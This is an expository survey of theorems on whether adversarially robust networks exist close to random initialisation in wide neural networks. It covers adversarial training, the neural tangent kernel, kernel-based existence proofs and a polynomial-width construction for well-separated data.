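# Whether an adversarially robust network exists close to random initialisation in wide neural networks

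## The question and the terms needed to state it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model fail. Image classifiers are the standard case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and it classified 99.2% of unseen digits correctly. A one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. A network is robust when no alteration within an agreed limit makes it fail.

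A separate body of theory, most of it from 2018 onwards, deals with very wide networks, which have a great many neurons in each hidden layer. In a wide enough network, gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly while each neuron's weights hardly move from their random starting values. A network that fits the data therefore exists close to almost any random start. Published results seem to disagree about whether a robust network exists there too. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) prove that one does, under assumptions about the data and the width. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that every network in a certain small neighbourhood of the start is easy to attack.

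### Adversarial loss and adversarial training

Robustness is defined relative to a limit on the attacker. For each input x, Gao and colleagues specify a perturbation set B(x), which contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. A common choice is the ball of all points within Euclidean distance ρ of x. If the sets around two training points touch, the points must share a label, since otherwise no classifier could be correct on both sets. Most of the theory also requires every input, perturbed or not, to have length 1.

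With n training inputs x_i and labels y_i, a network f_W with weights W, and a function ℓ that measures how far an output is from its label, the adversarial loss (or robust loss) is

L_rob(W) = (1/n) Σ_i max { ℓ(f_W(x′), y_i) : x′ in B(x_i) }.

Ordinary training loss is the same expression without the maximum. Because L_rob includes the maximum, a value below ε guarantees that no training point has a worst-case loss above nε, whatever method the attacker uses.

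Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, because the loss has many separate peaks inside each perturbation set, so researchers use an attack algorithm to find a high peak. They usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached had nearly equal heights. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum, though an isolated higher peak could still exist.

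At every step of adversarial training, such an attack alters each training input against the current network, and then the weights take one gradient step to lower the average loss on the altered inputs. The next step starts again from the original inputs, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. The gradient step treats the altered inputs as constants even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth losses and exact maximisers. Real networks and real attacks satisfy neither condition, but the shortcut still works. Training lowers L_A, the loss under one particular attack A, which can be smaller than L_rob, so a low L_A is weak evidence of robustness if A is a weak attack.

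The theory is meant to explain an observation from these early experiments. As Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the loss on freshly attacked training examples fell steadily. The final adversarial loss was lower for larger networks. For MNIST, they started with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled the network's size; for CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider. Very small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting one class for every input, although the same networks could learn to classify unaltered data well. Zhang and colleagues started from these results and asked why adversarial training so efficiently finds a network of feasible size that fits the training data robustly. The experiments measured loss and accuracy but don't show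 how far the weights moved during training, so a theory of networks near their random initialisation is only one candidate explanation.

### A network that is almost linear in its weights

Most of the theorems concern a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Here m is the width, w_r is the weight vector of hidden neuron r, and σ is the ReLU function, σ(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is "on" for an input x when w_r·x is positive; otherwise it is off and contributes nothing. Training changes only the hidden weights w_r. The output weights a_r keep their initial values, which have random signs and a common size. In the most common scaling, that size is 1/√m and each w_r starts as a standard Gaussian vector. The contributions of the m neurons then mostly cancel, leaving a starting output of order 1. Gao and colleagues use a mirrored initialisation, in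 which neurons come in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output signs, so the network's output starts at exactly zero for every input.

To see why small weight changes act almost linearly, suppose one neuron's starting weights w move by a vector u of length at most Δ. On an input x of length 1, w·x shifts by u·x, which is at most Δ in size. If w·x = 0.7 and u·x = −0.02, the activation goes from 0.7 to 0.68, a change of exactly u·x. If instead w·x = −0.7, the activation stays at zero. Either way the response is exactly linear in u. The neuron can switch between on and off only if |w·x| is no larger than Δ, and in that case the linear formula is wrong by at most Δ. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) built the convergence proof in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* on this fact. For Gaussian w, the probability that |w·x| ≤ Δ is at most 2Δ/√(2π),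 or about 0.8Δ.

If 10,000 such neurons, each with an output weight of ±0.01, all move by 0.02, the output changes by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. About half the neurons are off for any given input, so the achievable change is closer to 1, which is enough to fit a label of +1 or −1. On average, at most 160 neurons are close enough to zero to switch, and their combined contribution to the linear formula's error is at most 160 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.032.

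The linear formula for the whole network is the linearised network:

g_W(x) = f_W₀(x) + Σ_r a_r · 1[w_r⁰·x ≥ 0] · (w_r − w_r⁰)·x.

W₀ and w_r⁰ are the starting weights, and the bracket equals 1 if neuron r was on for x at the start and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call this formula a pseudo-network and leave out the first term, which is tiny in their scaling. The formula is linear in the weights but far from linear in x. Different neurons are on for different x, which allows g to represent complicated functions.

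The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how the linearised network learns. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined it through the gradients of the output with respect to the weights: K(x, z) is the inner product of the gradient at x with the gradient at z. It measures how much a training step on input z changes the output at input x. In a finite network K is random and drifts during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity it settles to a fixed function and stays there throughout training. For the ReLU network above and inputs of length 1, that function has a closed form, which appears in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019):

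K(x, z) = x·z (π − arccos(x·z)) / 2π.

The kernel equals 1/2 when x = z and 0 when the inputs are at right angles. For two inputs 0.1 radians apart it is 0.48, so a training step on one input changes the output at nearby inputs by almost as much. That makes robust fitting near initialisation at least plausible. Every kernel also has a space of functions it can represent, and the first existence theorem uses that space.

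Theorists call training "lazy" when the network and its linearised version stay close together until training stops. The definition comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), who showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that laziness depends mostly on scale. Training almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. They also found that convolutional networks used in practice did worse when trained in this regime, and they doubted that it explains the success of deep learning. Wang and colleagues instead use the term for a region of weight space, which contains all networks whose neurons each lie within C₀/√m of their starting point, for a constant C₀. Their theorem covers every network in that region, regardless of how it was found.

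### One unit for distance

The papers measure distance from initialisation in different ways, so comparing them requires a common unit. If every neuron moves by at most Δ, the output on an input of length 1 changes by at most Σ_r |a_r|·Δ, where a_r is the output weight of neuron r. We use this bound as the radius R. With output weights of size 1/√m, the sum is √m·Δ, so a radius R corresponds to Δ = R/√m. Zhang and colleagues use output weights of size m^(−1/3) and let each neuron move by up to R/m^(2/3), which gives m × m^(−1/3) × R/m^(2/3) = R. The constant C₀ of Wang and colleagues is a radius in the same unit. Gao and colleagues use output weights of size 1/√m but bound the total Euclidean movement of all the hidden weights by R. This also limits the change in output to R, but their ball is larger than the per-neuron one because it allows a few neurons to move far if the others move little.

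Each neuron moves less as the network widens, but R need not shrink, and it cannot go to zero if the network is to learn anything. A network that initially outputs 0 and has to output 1 needs R of at least 1 at any width. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, object for this reason to the common explanation that wide networks act linearly because their weights barely move. Single weights change by about 1/√m, but the total Euclidean change stays of order 1. Networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer become linear across a ball of any fixed radius because their curvature vanishes. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights has size of order 1/√m, while the gradient keeps its size. "Close to initialisation" can therefore mean R = 1 or R = 1,000, and much of the apparent disagreement between the theorems depends on how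 big R is.

Despite the common unit, the linearisation error differs between the two scalings. In the 1/√m scaling, the error of the linearised network on a fixed input is of order R²/√m, by the same count of switching neurons as above. Zhang and colleagues start from much smaller hidden weights, so a move of R/m^(2/3) is larger relative to the weights and more neurons switch. Their error bound is of order R²/m^(1/6), so for the same R they need a much wider network before the linearisation is accurate.

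### Why the ordinary convergence proofs do not carry over

For ordinary training loss, the existence of a good network near initialisation is easy to show. In this region, the outputs on the n training inputs change linearly with the weights. Let J be the Jacobian, the n × p matrix whose rows are the gradients of these outputs with respect to the p weights. Fitting the labels means finding a weight change u with Ju = y − f(W₀), where y lists the labels and f(W₀) lists the outputs at the initial weights W₀. This system has n equations and p unknowns, with p far larger than n. If the rows of J are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels, and the shortest one has length at most ‖y − f(W₀)‖/α, where α is the smallest singular value of J.

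*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) made this rigorous for nonlinear models. If the singular values of J stay above α throughout a ball of radius 4‖y − f(W₀)‖/α, and J does not vary too quickly there, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to zero loss without leaving the ball. Du and colleagues showed that wide ReLU networks have the required property as long as no two training inputs are parallel. The width they require grows like n⁶/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs.

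The argument fails at its first step for adversarial loss, because each perturbation set contains infinitely many inputs and each input adds an equation. A network with p weights can satisfy at most p independent equations for arbitrary right-hand sides. The rows for two neighbouring inputs are also nearly identical, so α falls towards zero as inputs are added and the bound on the distance becomes useless. Chizat and colleagues make the general point in passing that a model can fit arbitrary targets near its initialisation only if the output space has finite dimension.

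Using only the worst input in each perturbation set would keep the number of equations at n, but the worst input depends on the weights. When the weights change to correct the output at that input, the maximum moves elsewhere in the set. If a heuristic attack chooses the input, its choice may jump as the weights change, and the loss is then not even continuous in the weights, as Gao and colleagues point out.

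The linear approximation must also make f and g agree on all inputs at once, because an attacker chooses the input after seeing the random weights. The count of 160 switching neurons was for one input chosen without knowledge of them. Zhang and colleagues note that extending the earlier probability bounds to all inputs in the standard way would require a width exponential in the input dimension d. They prove that the approximation fails at a fixed input with probability only about exp(−m^(1/3)). Summed over a very fine grid of inputs, this probability stays small even when the width is only polynomial in d.

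None of this rules out a robust network near initialisation. The label is the same across each perturbation set, so the robust targets are not arbitrary, and an approximate fit is enough. But the network's existence no longer follows from the rank of a matrix, so a proof has to construct the network. Convergence theorems for adversarial training bound the loss that training reaches by the loss of the best network within radius R, plus a small error. The method comes from online learning, where such a comparison is called regret. If the best network within that radius has high loss, the bound does not guarantee that training reaches low loss.

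### Three questions to keep apart

The question is whether a robust network exists within radius R of the random initialisation in weight space, regardless of whether a training algorithm would find it. "Robust" here means robust on the training points and their perturbation sets.

The existence of such a network does not settle whether adversarial training reaches it, which may depend on how long training runs. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts a 2019 proof that training for a suitable time attains the best robust weights in a small neighbourhood with a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually worsens robustness.

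Robustness on new data is measured by the robust test error, which Wang and colleagues define as the probability that a freshly drawn input has a misclassified point somewhere in its perturbation set. This error can be high even when the adversarial training loss is low. The training loss of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network fell steadily, but the network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% of them under a 20-step PGD attack. According to *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023), earlier theoretical work had either assumed special data distributions or given guarantees for training error only.

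## The first existence theorem, by way of kernels

Gao and colleagues gave the earliest proof that a robust network exists near initialisation. They assume that the function space of the neural tangent kernel contains a robust classifier, and prove that a small change to the random weights of a wide enough network makes it approximate this classifier at every input on the unit sphere. A width of order R⁴/ε² is enough for a robust loss of ε, where R is a radius that does not grow with the width.

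### The function space of a kernel

If the second argument of a kernel K(x, z) is held at a point z, K(·, z) is a function of the first argument alone. Weighted sums of such functions, f = Σ_j c_j K(·, z_j), together with the limits of such sums, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm of a finite sum is given by

‖f‖² = Σ_j Σ_k c_j c_k K(z_j, z_k).

The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes this norm as a measure of size and smoothness together: it is large if f takes large values or if f is not smooth. The "reproducing" property is that f(x) equals the inner product of f with K(·, x). Two inequalities follow from it:

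|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √K(x, x)

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(K(x, x) + K(z, z) − 2K(x, z)).

The first inequality implies that two functions close in norm are close at every input, which the proof uses later. The second sets a minimum norm for any function that separates nearby inputs. Suppose f must equal +1 at x and −1 at z. With the ReLU kernel of the previous section, ‖f‖ must be at least 2 if x and z are at right angles, and at least 10.4 if they are 0.1 radians apart. A robust classifier must keep its value across each perturbation set and switch in the remaining gap, so the minimum norm it needs is at least as large as for a function that only has to be correct at the two centres.

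### What the theorem assumes

The network has one hidden layer with m neurons in mirrored pairs, output weights ±1/√m and Gaussian starting weights. Its activation σ must have a derivative σ′ that never exceeds a constant C in size and never changes faster than at rate C. The loss must be convex and smooth in the output, zero when the output equals the label, and must change at a rate of at most L. For this network the neural tangent kernel is

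K(x, z) = E_w[ x·z σ′(w·x) σ′(w·z) ],

where the average is over Gaussian w.

The main condition, Assumption 5.2, is that for every ε > 0, the RKHS of this kernel contains a function g with |g(x′) − y_i| ≤ ε for every training point i and every x′ in B(x_i). Theorem 5.2 then states that for every ε > 0 there is a radius R, depending on the data, the perturbation sets and ε, such that if m is at least of order R⁴/ε², then with probability at least 0.99 over the initialisation, some W within distance R of the initial weights has L_rob(W) ≤ ε.

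The usual justification for Assumption 5.2 is universality. A kernel is universal if functions in its RKHS can approximate every continuous function on the input domain with arbitrarily small worst-case error. Perturbation sets with different labels do not touch, so some continuous function equals the correct label throughout each set. If the kernel is universal, its RKHS contains a function within ε of that one. Gao and colleagues remark that universality can be checked for a large class of activations, but they assume the condition in the general theorem.

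It is a real restriction, even for well-behaved activations. The function tanh meets both conditions on σ′, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so a network of this form, which has no bias terms, gives opposite outputs at x and −x. If the training set contains both points with the same label, no weights fit them, however far the weights are from initialisation. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) points out a related defect in the two-layer ReLU kernel, whose RKHS on the sphere contains few odd functions. Appending a constant coordinate to every input removes this particular obstacle, because no two inputs are then opposite. For networks of at least three layers, *Beyond ReLU* (2025) proves universality when the activation is infinitely smooth, not a polynomial, and neither even nor odd.

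### From a function to a set of weight changes

Imagine a network with infinitely many hidden neurons, in which the neuron that starts at w moves in proportion to a vector v(w). To first order, and after suitable scaling, the output becomes

h(x) = E_w[ v(w)·x σ′(w·x) ].

Let R be the length of the longest vector v(w). Gao and colleagues write the same expression as an integral and call R the RF-norm of h, for "random features". If R is finite, a finite network can approximate h by moving each neuron a short way.

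Every finite kernel sum is of this kind. Substituting the definition of K into f = Σ_j c_j K(·, z_j) gives v(w) = Σ_j c_j σ′(w·z_j) z_j, and when every z_j is on the unit sphere, the length of v(w) is at most C Σ_j |c_j|. Finite kernel sums can approximate any function in the RKHS arbitrarily closely in norm, and therefore at every input. So there is a finite kernel sum h, with finite R, that is as close as desired to the robust function g of Assumption 5.2 everywhere on the sphere.

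This step of the theorem gives no bound on R, because the coefficients of the kernel sum are finite but can be arbitrarily large, and a closer stand-in may need larger ones. Knowing the RKHS norm would not bound R either. For kernels that are averages over random neurons, Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, identifies the RKHS norm with the smallest possible root-mean-square size of the coefficients. R is their maximum size, so it is at least as large as the norm and can be much larger.

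The next step replaces the average over all w by an average over the neurons that the network actually has. A network of width m contains m/2 mirrored pairs, whose starting weights are m/2 independent draws of w. This gives

ĥ(x) = (2/m) Σ_r v(w_r)·x σ′(w_r·x), with r running over the pairs.

At an input fixed in advance, ĥ differs from h by an amount of order R/√m, as with any average of independent terms. Robustness requires a bound on the largest difference over the whole sphere. Redrawing one pair changes this largest difference by at most 4CR/m, and a standard concentration result, McDiarmid's inequality, then keeps it near its mean. The mean reduces to the expected length of a sum of Gaussian vectors with random signs, which contributes a factor √d. With probability at least 1 − δ,

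max_x |ĥ(x) − h(x)| ≤ CR/√(m/2) · (2√d + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

Covering every input at once therefore costs a factor of √d in accuracy, or d in width.

Mirrored initialisation makes it easy to write ĥ as a change of weights. Let neuron r have output weight a_r/√m, with a_r = ±1, so that its twin has −a_r/√m. If we move neuron r by a_r v(w_r)/√m and its twin by the negative of this, each move changes the output, to first order, by v(w_r)·x σ′(w_r·x)/m, and these changes sum over all pairs to exactly ĥ(x). The network's output starts at zero everywhere, so there is no random initial output to cancel.

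No neuron moves further than R/√m, and the total Euclidean movement is at most R. The network therefore lies in the smaller, per-neuron neighbourhood as well as the one in the theorem. The printed proof uses half this value for R, which only affects constants.

### Why the width is of order R⁴/ε²

The real network differs from its first-order expansion by at most CR²/(2√m). Because σ′ changes at a rate of at most C, moving one neuron's weights by R/√m produces an error of at most CR²/(2m) in the expansion of its activation, whatever the input. Summing these errors over m neurons with output weights of size 1/√m gives the bound.

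This step needs a smooth activation. The derivative of ReLU jumps at zero, so no constant C exists, and a proof for ReLU has to count switching neurons instead. Gao and colleagues state in a footnote that similar approximation results hold for ReLU, but their theorem does not cover that case.

We choose g within ε/(3L) of the labels on every perturbation set, choose h within ε/(3L) of g, and make the network wide enough to stay within ε/(3L) of h. These errors sum to at most ε/L, so the output is within ε/L of the correct label at every allowed perturbation of every training point, and the loss there is at most ε. This bounds the worst training point as well as the average. The remainder is small enough once m is of order R⁴/ε², and the sampling error is small enough once m is of order R²d/ε². The stated width therefore suffices if R² is at least of order d. For a smaller R, the sampling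 error determines the required width.

For example, suppose that C = 1 and that some robust function has R = 100 in dimension d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. With ten billion neurons, the sampling error is at most about 0.083 (for δ = 0.01) and the remainder is at most 0.05. Each neuron moves by at most 0.001 from a starting vector of length about 28. Making the network four times as wide halves all three bounds, while R stays at 100.

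R does not depend on the width m because the data, the perturbation sets and ε determine h, and h determines R, before the width is chosen or the random weights are drawn. The same R then works for all larger widths. Gao and colleagues' theorems about training rely on this fixed radius.

This construction probably allows a smaller width than R⁴/ε². The twins move in opposite directions and have opposite output signs, so their second-order errors cancel if σ is twice differentiable. If σ″ also changes at a bounded rate, the remainder is of order R³/m, and a width of order R²d/ε² + R³/ε is enough for existence. Gao and colleagues do not use this cancellation, and their training theorem for the same network needs R⁴/ε² anyway.

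The network produced by the proof need not be smooth in the RKHS sense. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, note that finite-width networks and their linearisations lie outside the RKHS of the limiting kernel and may lack the smoothness of its members. The network in the proof is robust because it stays close to h at every input. If it were close to h only on average, an attacker could find inputs where the two differ substantially.

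### How large the radius and the width may be

The theorem proves that if the kernel's space contains a robust function, then sufficiently wide networks near initialisation can also be robust. The required width depends on R, and the known bounds on the norms involved are enormous in high dimension.

Bach considered functions on the unit sphere that are bounded by 1 and change at a rate of at most 1, and asked how large an RKHS norm is needed to approximate any of them within ε at every point. For random neurons with activation max(z, 0)^α in d input dimensions, and for functions of the right parity, the bound on the norm grows like ε^−(α + d/2 − 1), ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on d. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 10⁵ for d = 10 and 10³⁹² for d = 784. Bach also constructed a function for which the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, so a better proof cannot remove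 the exponential dependence on d for Lipschitz functions in general. These figures are for a kernel of random neurons, not the neural tangent kernel, but Gao and colleagues cite the same work to explain why their bounds are exponential in the dimension.

The exponent also grows with α, so a smoother activation makes the norm larger. The theorem assumes smoothness, which makes the remainder easy to control but also shrinks the RKHS. For the infinitely smooth activations that *Beyond ReLU* covers, every function in the RKHS has square-integrable derivatives of all orders. A robust classifier has to be nearly flat on each perturbation set but may have to be steep between these sets.

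Gao and colleagues calculate an explicit width for one activation, the quadratic ReLU σ(z) = max(z, 0)², with starting weights drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d. Here they replace Assumption 5.2 with a condition on the data, because the RKHS contains every function of the right parity that has about (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives. They give the parity as even, which appears to be a slip. Since max(z, 0)² = z²/2 + z|z|/2, the functions in this space are odd apart from a quadratic part. To remove the parity restriction, they suggest appending a 1 to every input, which adds one input dimension. This works for either parity because all the data then lie in one half of the sphere, and a function given on that half can be extended to either an even or an odd function.

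The calculation starts from an earlier result of Bach's that bounds the average squared error of a random-neuron approximation by roughly 1/m, times a factor exponential in d. To get from the average to the worst case, Gao and colleagues use the fact that the difference between target and approximation changes at a bounded rate. If this difference exceeds ε at one point, it stays of order ε over a patch whose radius is proportional to ε. On a sphere of dimension d − 1, such a patch contributes about ε² × ε^(d−1) = ε^(d+1) to the average squared error. Pushing the average below that level rules out the bad point, and it takes a width of order

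m ≈ C_data · ε^−(d+1) · log(1/ε),

where C_data depends on the data and the perturbation sets.

With C_data set to one and the logarithm dropped, ε = 0.1 and d = 10 give 10¹¹ neurons. MNIST images have d = 784, which gives 10⁷⁸⁵. These figures are probably underestimates, because C_data is unlikely to be near one. For d = 10, the target function needs seven bounded derivatives. If it is constant on the perturbation sets and goes from −1 to +1 across a gap of 0.1, its seventh derivative exceeds ten million somewhere in the gap.

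The exponent d + 1 arises partly because this proof goes through average error. If the target is smooth enough, some choice of displacement vectors v(w) of bounded length represents it exactly, and the sampling bound given earlier then makes the width grow only like 1/ε². The width still depends on the dimension through R, which involves high derivatives of the target.

*Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation* (Ji, Telgarsky and Xian, 2019) gives explicit sizes for ReLU networks. It also assigns a displacement to each starting weight and then samples neurons. The target can be any continuous function, and δ is an input distance over which it changes by at most ε. The longest displacement, which is R in the unit used here, grows like δ^−5(d+1), and the width grows like δ^−10d, before further factors in d and ε. For δ = 0.1 and d = 10, that means a radius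 of at least 10⁵⁵ and a width of about 10¹⁰⁰. When the weights may go anywhere, nearly the same proof needs only about δ^−2d neurons, or 10²⁰. Both widths are upper bounds, so staying near initialisation may not require that many more neurons, and the paper leaves the gap as an open problem. Its main theorem also measures error on average over inputs, which is too weak to establish robustness.

Gao and colleagues do not claim that their widths are realistic. They write that the approximation results "only offer qualitative guidance on existence of robust classifiers", and they believe that the radius needed in practice is smaller than the theorem requires. They suggest that real data may have few underlying dimensions, and that the bound could depend on that smaller number. The kernel argument alone does not give such a bound, at least when it is the function to be learned that depends on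 few dimensions. Bach showed that, for random-neuron kernels, a function that varies along only one direction of the input needs about as many derivatives to belong to the RKHS as a function that varies along all of them.

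## A polynomial-width construction for well-separated data

The width in Gao and colleagues' kernel argument is exponential in the input dimension d. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by constructing a specific robust function, a sum of polynomials with one term per training point, and proving that some ReLU network near initialisation approximates it closely everywhere. Their width is polynomial in d, provided the training points are far enough apart.

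For a training set with separation γ and any ε between 0 and 1, their theorem gives a width and a radius,

M₀ = poly(d, (n/ε)^(1/γ)) and R = poly((n/ε)^(1/γ)),

where poly stands for some fixed power of its arguments. At every width m ≥ M₀, some network within radius R of the random start has L_rob ≤ ε. The probability of this, over the random start, is at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor. As in the kernel theorem, R does not grow with m, and here it does not depend on d either.

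The network has one hidden layer with biases, f(x) = Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x + b_r). The hidden weights and biases start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, and the output weights are ±m^(−1/3). Only the hidden weights w_r may change. Every input has length 1 and a last coordinate equal to 1/2, and an attacker must preserve both properties. Rescaling the data and appending two coordinates brings any bounded data set into this form. Labels lie between −1 and 1. The loss is convex, 1-Lipschitz and zero when the output equals the label, so an output within ε of the label has a loss of at most ε.

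### The separation condition

A training set has separation γ if every two training inputs are at least δ apart and γ ≤ δ(δ − 2ρ). A positive γ therefore requires δ > 2ρ, so the balls of radius ρ around the training points do not touch. The condition applies even to pairs with the same label, so two nearly identical photographs of the same cat violate it, although they pose no difficulty for a robust classifier.

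The product δ(δ − 2ρ) comes from inner products. Two vectors u and v of length 1 satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v. An attacker can move x_i a distance of at most ρ to a point x̃, so x_i·x̃ is at least 1 − ρ²/2. Any other training point x_j is at least δ − ρ away from x̃, so x_j·x̃ is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. The gap between these two values is δ(δ − 2ρ)/2, or γ/2 for the largest γ allowed. The training point that has the largest inner product with x̃ is therefore the one the attacker started from.

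Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to expect γ to be of order 1. First, if the inputs were uniformly distributed over the allowed part of the sphere in high dimension, typical distances between them would be close to √(3/2) ≈ 1.225. Second, ρ is usually at most 0.05 in practice. These values give γ ≈ 1.38. An attacked input then has an inner product of at least 0.998 with its own training point and at most 0.31 with any other.

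They also sampled 500 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the whole set. They conclude that probably only a very small fraction of the images are too close to their neighbours. This is weak evidence for the condition, because δ is the smallest distance over all pairs. If 100 of the 50,000 training images had a near-duplicate, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can drop such images from the training set and count them as errors, which raises the error rate only slightly if there are few of them.

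### A cap around every training point

The robust function is

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x),

where q is a polynomial in one variable. It should be close to 1 when its argument is at least 1 − ρ²/2 and close to 0 when its argument is at most 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. Each training point then contributes a cap of height y_i on the sphere, which covers the point's own perturbation set and has died away before the next one begins.

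At an attacked version of x_i, the i-th term should equal y_i and the other n − 1 terms should vanish. Errors in the n terms can add up, so Zhang and colleagues require q to be accurate to ε/(3n) on both ranges, which keeps the total error to at most ε/3. The function f* is a robust lookup table, and it outputs roughly zero at any input at least δ − ρ away from every training point, whatever the input's true class.

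A step from 0 to 1 is a shifted and rescaled sign function, so it is enough to find a polynomial close to the sign function on [−1, 1] outside a short interval (−η, η). After rescaling, η = γ/8. Frostig, Musco and colleagues (2016), in *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis*, had already built such a polynomial for a problem in numerical linear algebra. They start from

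p_k(x) = ∫₀ˣ (1 − y²)^k dy / ∫₀¹ (1 − y²)^k dy.

For large k, the integrand is a narrow peak at zero, so the integral rises steeply there and is nearly flat elsewhere. For positive x the error is at most e^(−kx²)/(x√k). An error of ε₁ at x = η requires k to be about ln(1/ε₁)/η², and the polynomial has degree 2k + 1.

A random-walk argument then reduces the degree from order 1/η² to order 1/η. The power z^s equals the average of the Chebyshev polynomial T_S(z), where S is the end point of a walk of s random steps of ±1 and T_S has degree |S|. Such a walk rarely ends much further than √s from its start. Leaving out the walks that do changes the average very little and leaves a polynomial of degree about √s, up to a logarithmic factor. For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 1.225 and ρ = 0.05, this reduces the degree from about 1,000 to about 300.

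Zhang and colleagues state that q has degree at most

D = (24/γ) ln(48n/ε)

and coefficients of size at most O(2^(6D)/γ). They had to prove the coefficient bound themselves, since the earlier work needed only the degree. Here the coefficients matter more than the degree, because they determine how far the weights must move.

No polynomial can approximate the sign function with a much lower degree. Allen-Zhu and Li (2016), in *Faster Principal Component Regression and Stable Matrix Chebyshev Approximation*, give the optimal order as ln(1/ε₁)/η. Eremenko and Yuditskii (2008), in *Uniform approximation of sgn x by polynomials and entire functions*, found the exact rate: for degree 2k + 1, the smallest possible error behaves like

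(1 − η)/√(πηk) · ((1 − η)/(1 + η))^k.

For the values above, this formula gives a degree of about 75, while Zhang and colleagues' bound gives 296. The degree from their bound is therefore at most about four times what this method requires.

### Moving one weight per neuron

To reproduce f* with a linearised network, Zhang and colleagues divide the hidden neurons into n blocks of m/n and assign each block to one training point. The block for x_i has to produce the single cap y_i q(x_i·x).

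For this they use a lemma of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang. Let u be a standard Gaussian vector and β a standard Gaussian number, which correspond to a neuron's starting weights and bias after multiplication by √m. For any polynomial φ and any small error ε₂, the lemma supplies a bounded function h such that, for every x of length 1,

E[ 1[u·x + β ≥ 0] · h(x_i·u, β) ] = φ(x_i·x), up to an error of ε₂.

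The left-hand side averages h over the neurons that are on for the input x. Because a Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, this average can depend on x only through x_i·x. The lemma's content is that a suitable h produces the desired dependence and is not too large. If φ has coefficients α_j, then |h| never exceeds

H = Σ_j c^j (1 + (ln(1/ε₂)/j)^(j/2)) |α_j|,

where c > 1 is an unspecified constant. A polynomial with large coefficients or a high degree can therefore force large values of h, and so large movements of the weights.

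For each neuron r in the block for x_i, only the last coordinate of the weight vector changes, by 2h/(a_r·m/n), where h is evaluated at that neuron's starting weights. The last coordinate of every input is 1/2, so this change adds exactly h/(m/n) to the linearised output for inputs on which the neuron was initially active, and nothing for other inputs. The sum of these contributions over the block is a sample average that estimates the expectation in the lemma.

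All other weights stay at their random values. Moving a weight on a constant coordinate has the same effect as moving a bias, and Zhang and colleagues remark in the published version that biases can replace the extra coordinate. So there is a robust network near initialisation in which the neurons respond to the same random input directions as before training, and only their thresholds have shifted slightly. The caps get their shape from the pattern of which neurons are active in which regions, and random weights already provide that pattern.

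With output weights of size m^(−1/3), each neuron moves by at most 2nH/m^(2/3), so the radius R is of order nH. The factor n arises because each cap can use only 1/n of the neurons.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang had shown only that the error is small on average over a data distribution, which is too weak for robustness. At one fixed input, a block's sample average differs from its target by more than ε₃ with probability at most about exp(−(m/n)·ε₃²/H²). Keeping the error within ε₃ at every input requires on the order of d·H²/ε₃² neurons per block. The same argument can be used to determine whether the real network stays close to the linearised one.

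### Agreement between the real and the linearised network

The remaining step shows that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), every network f within radius R of initialisation satisfies

max_x |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ O(R²/m^(1/6)),

where g is the linearised network without its starting output, and the maximum is over all allowed inputs.

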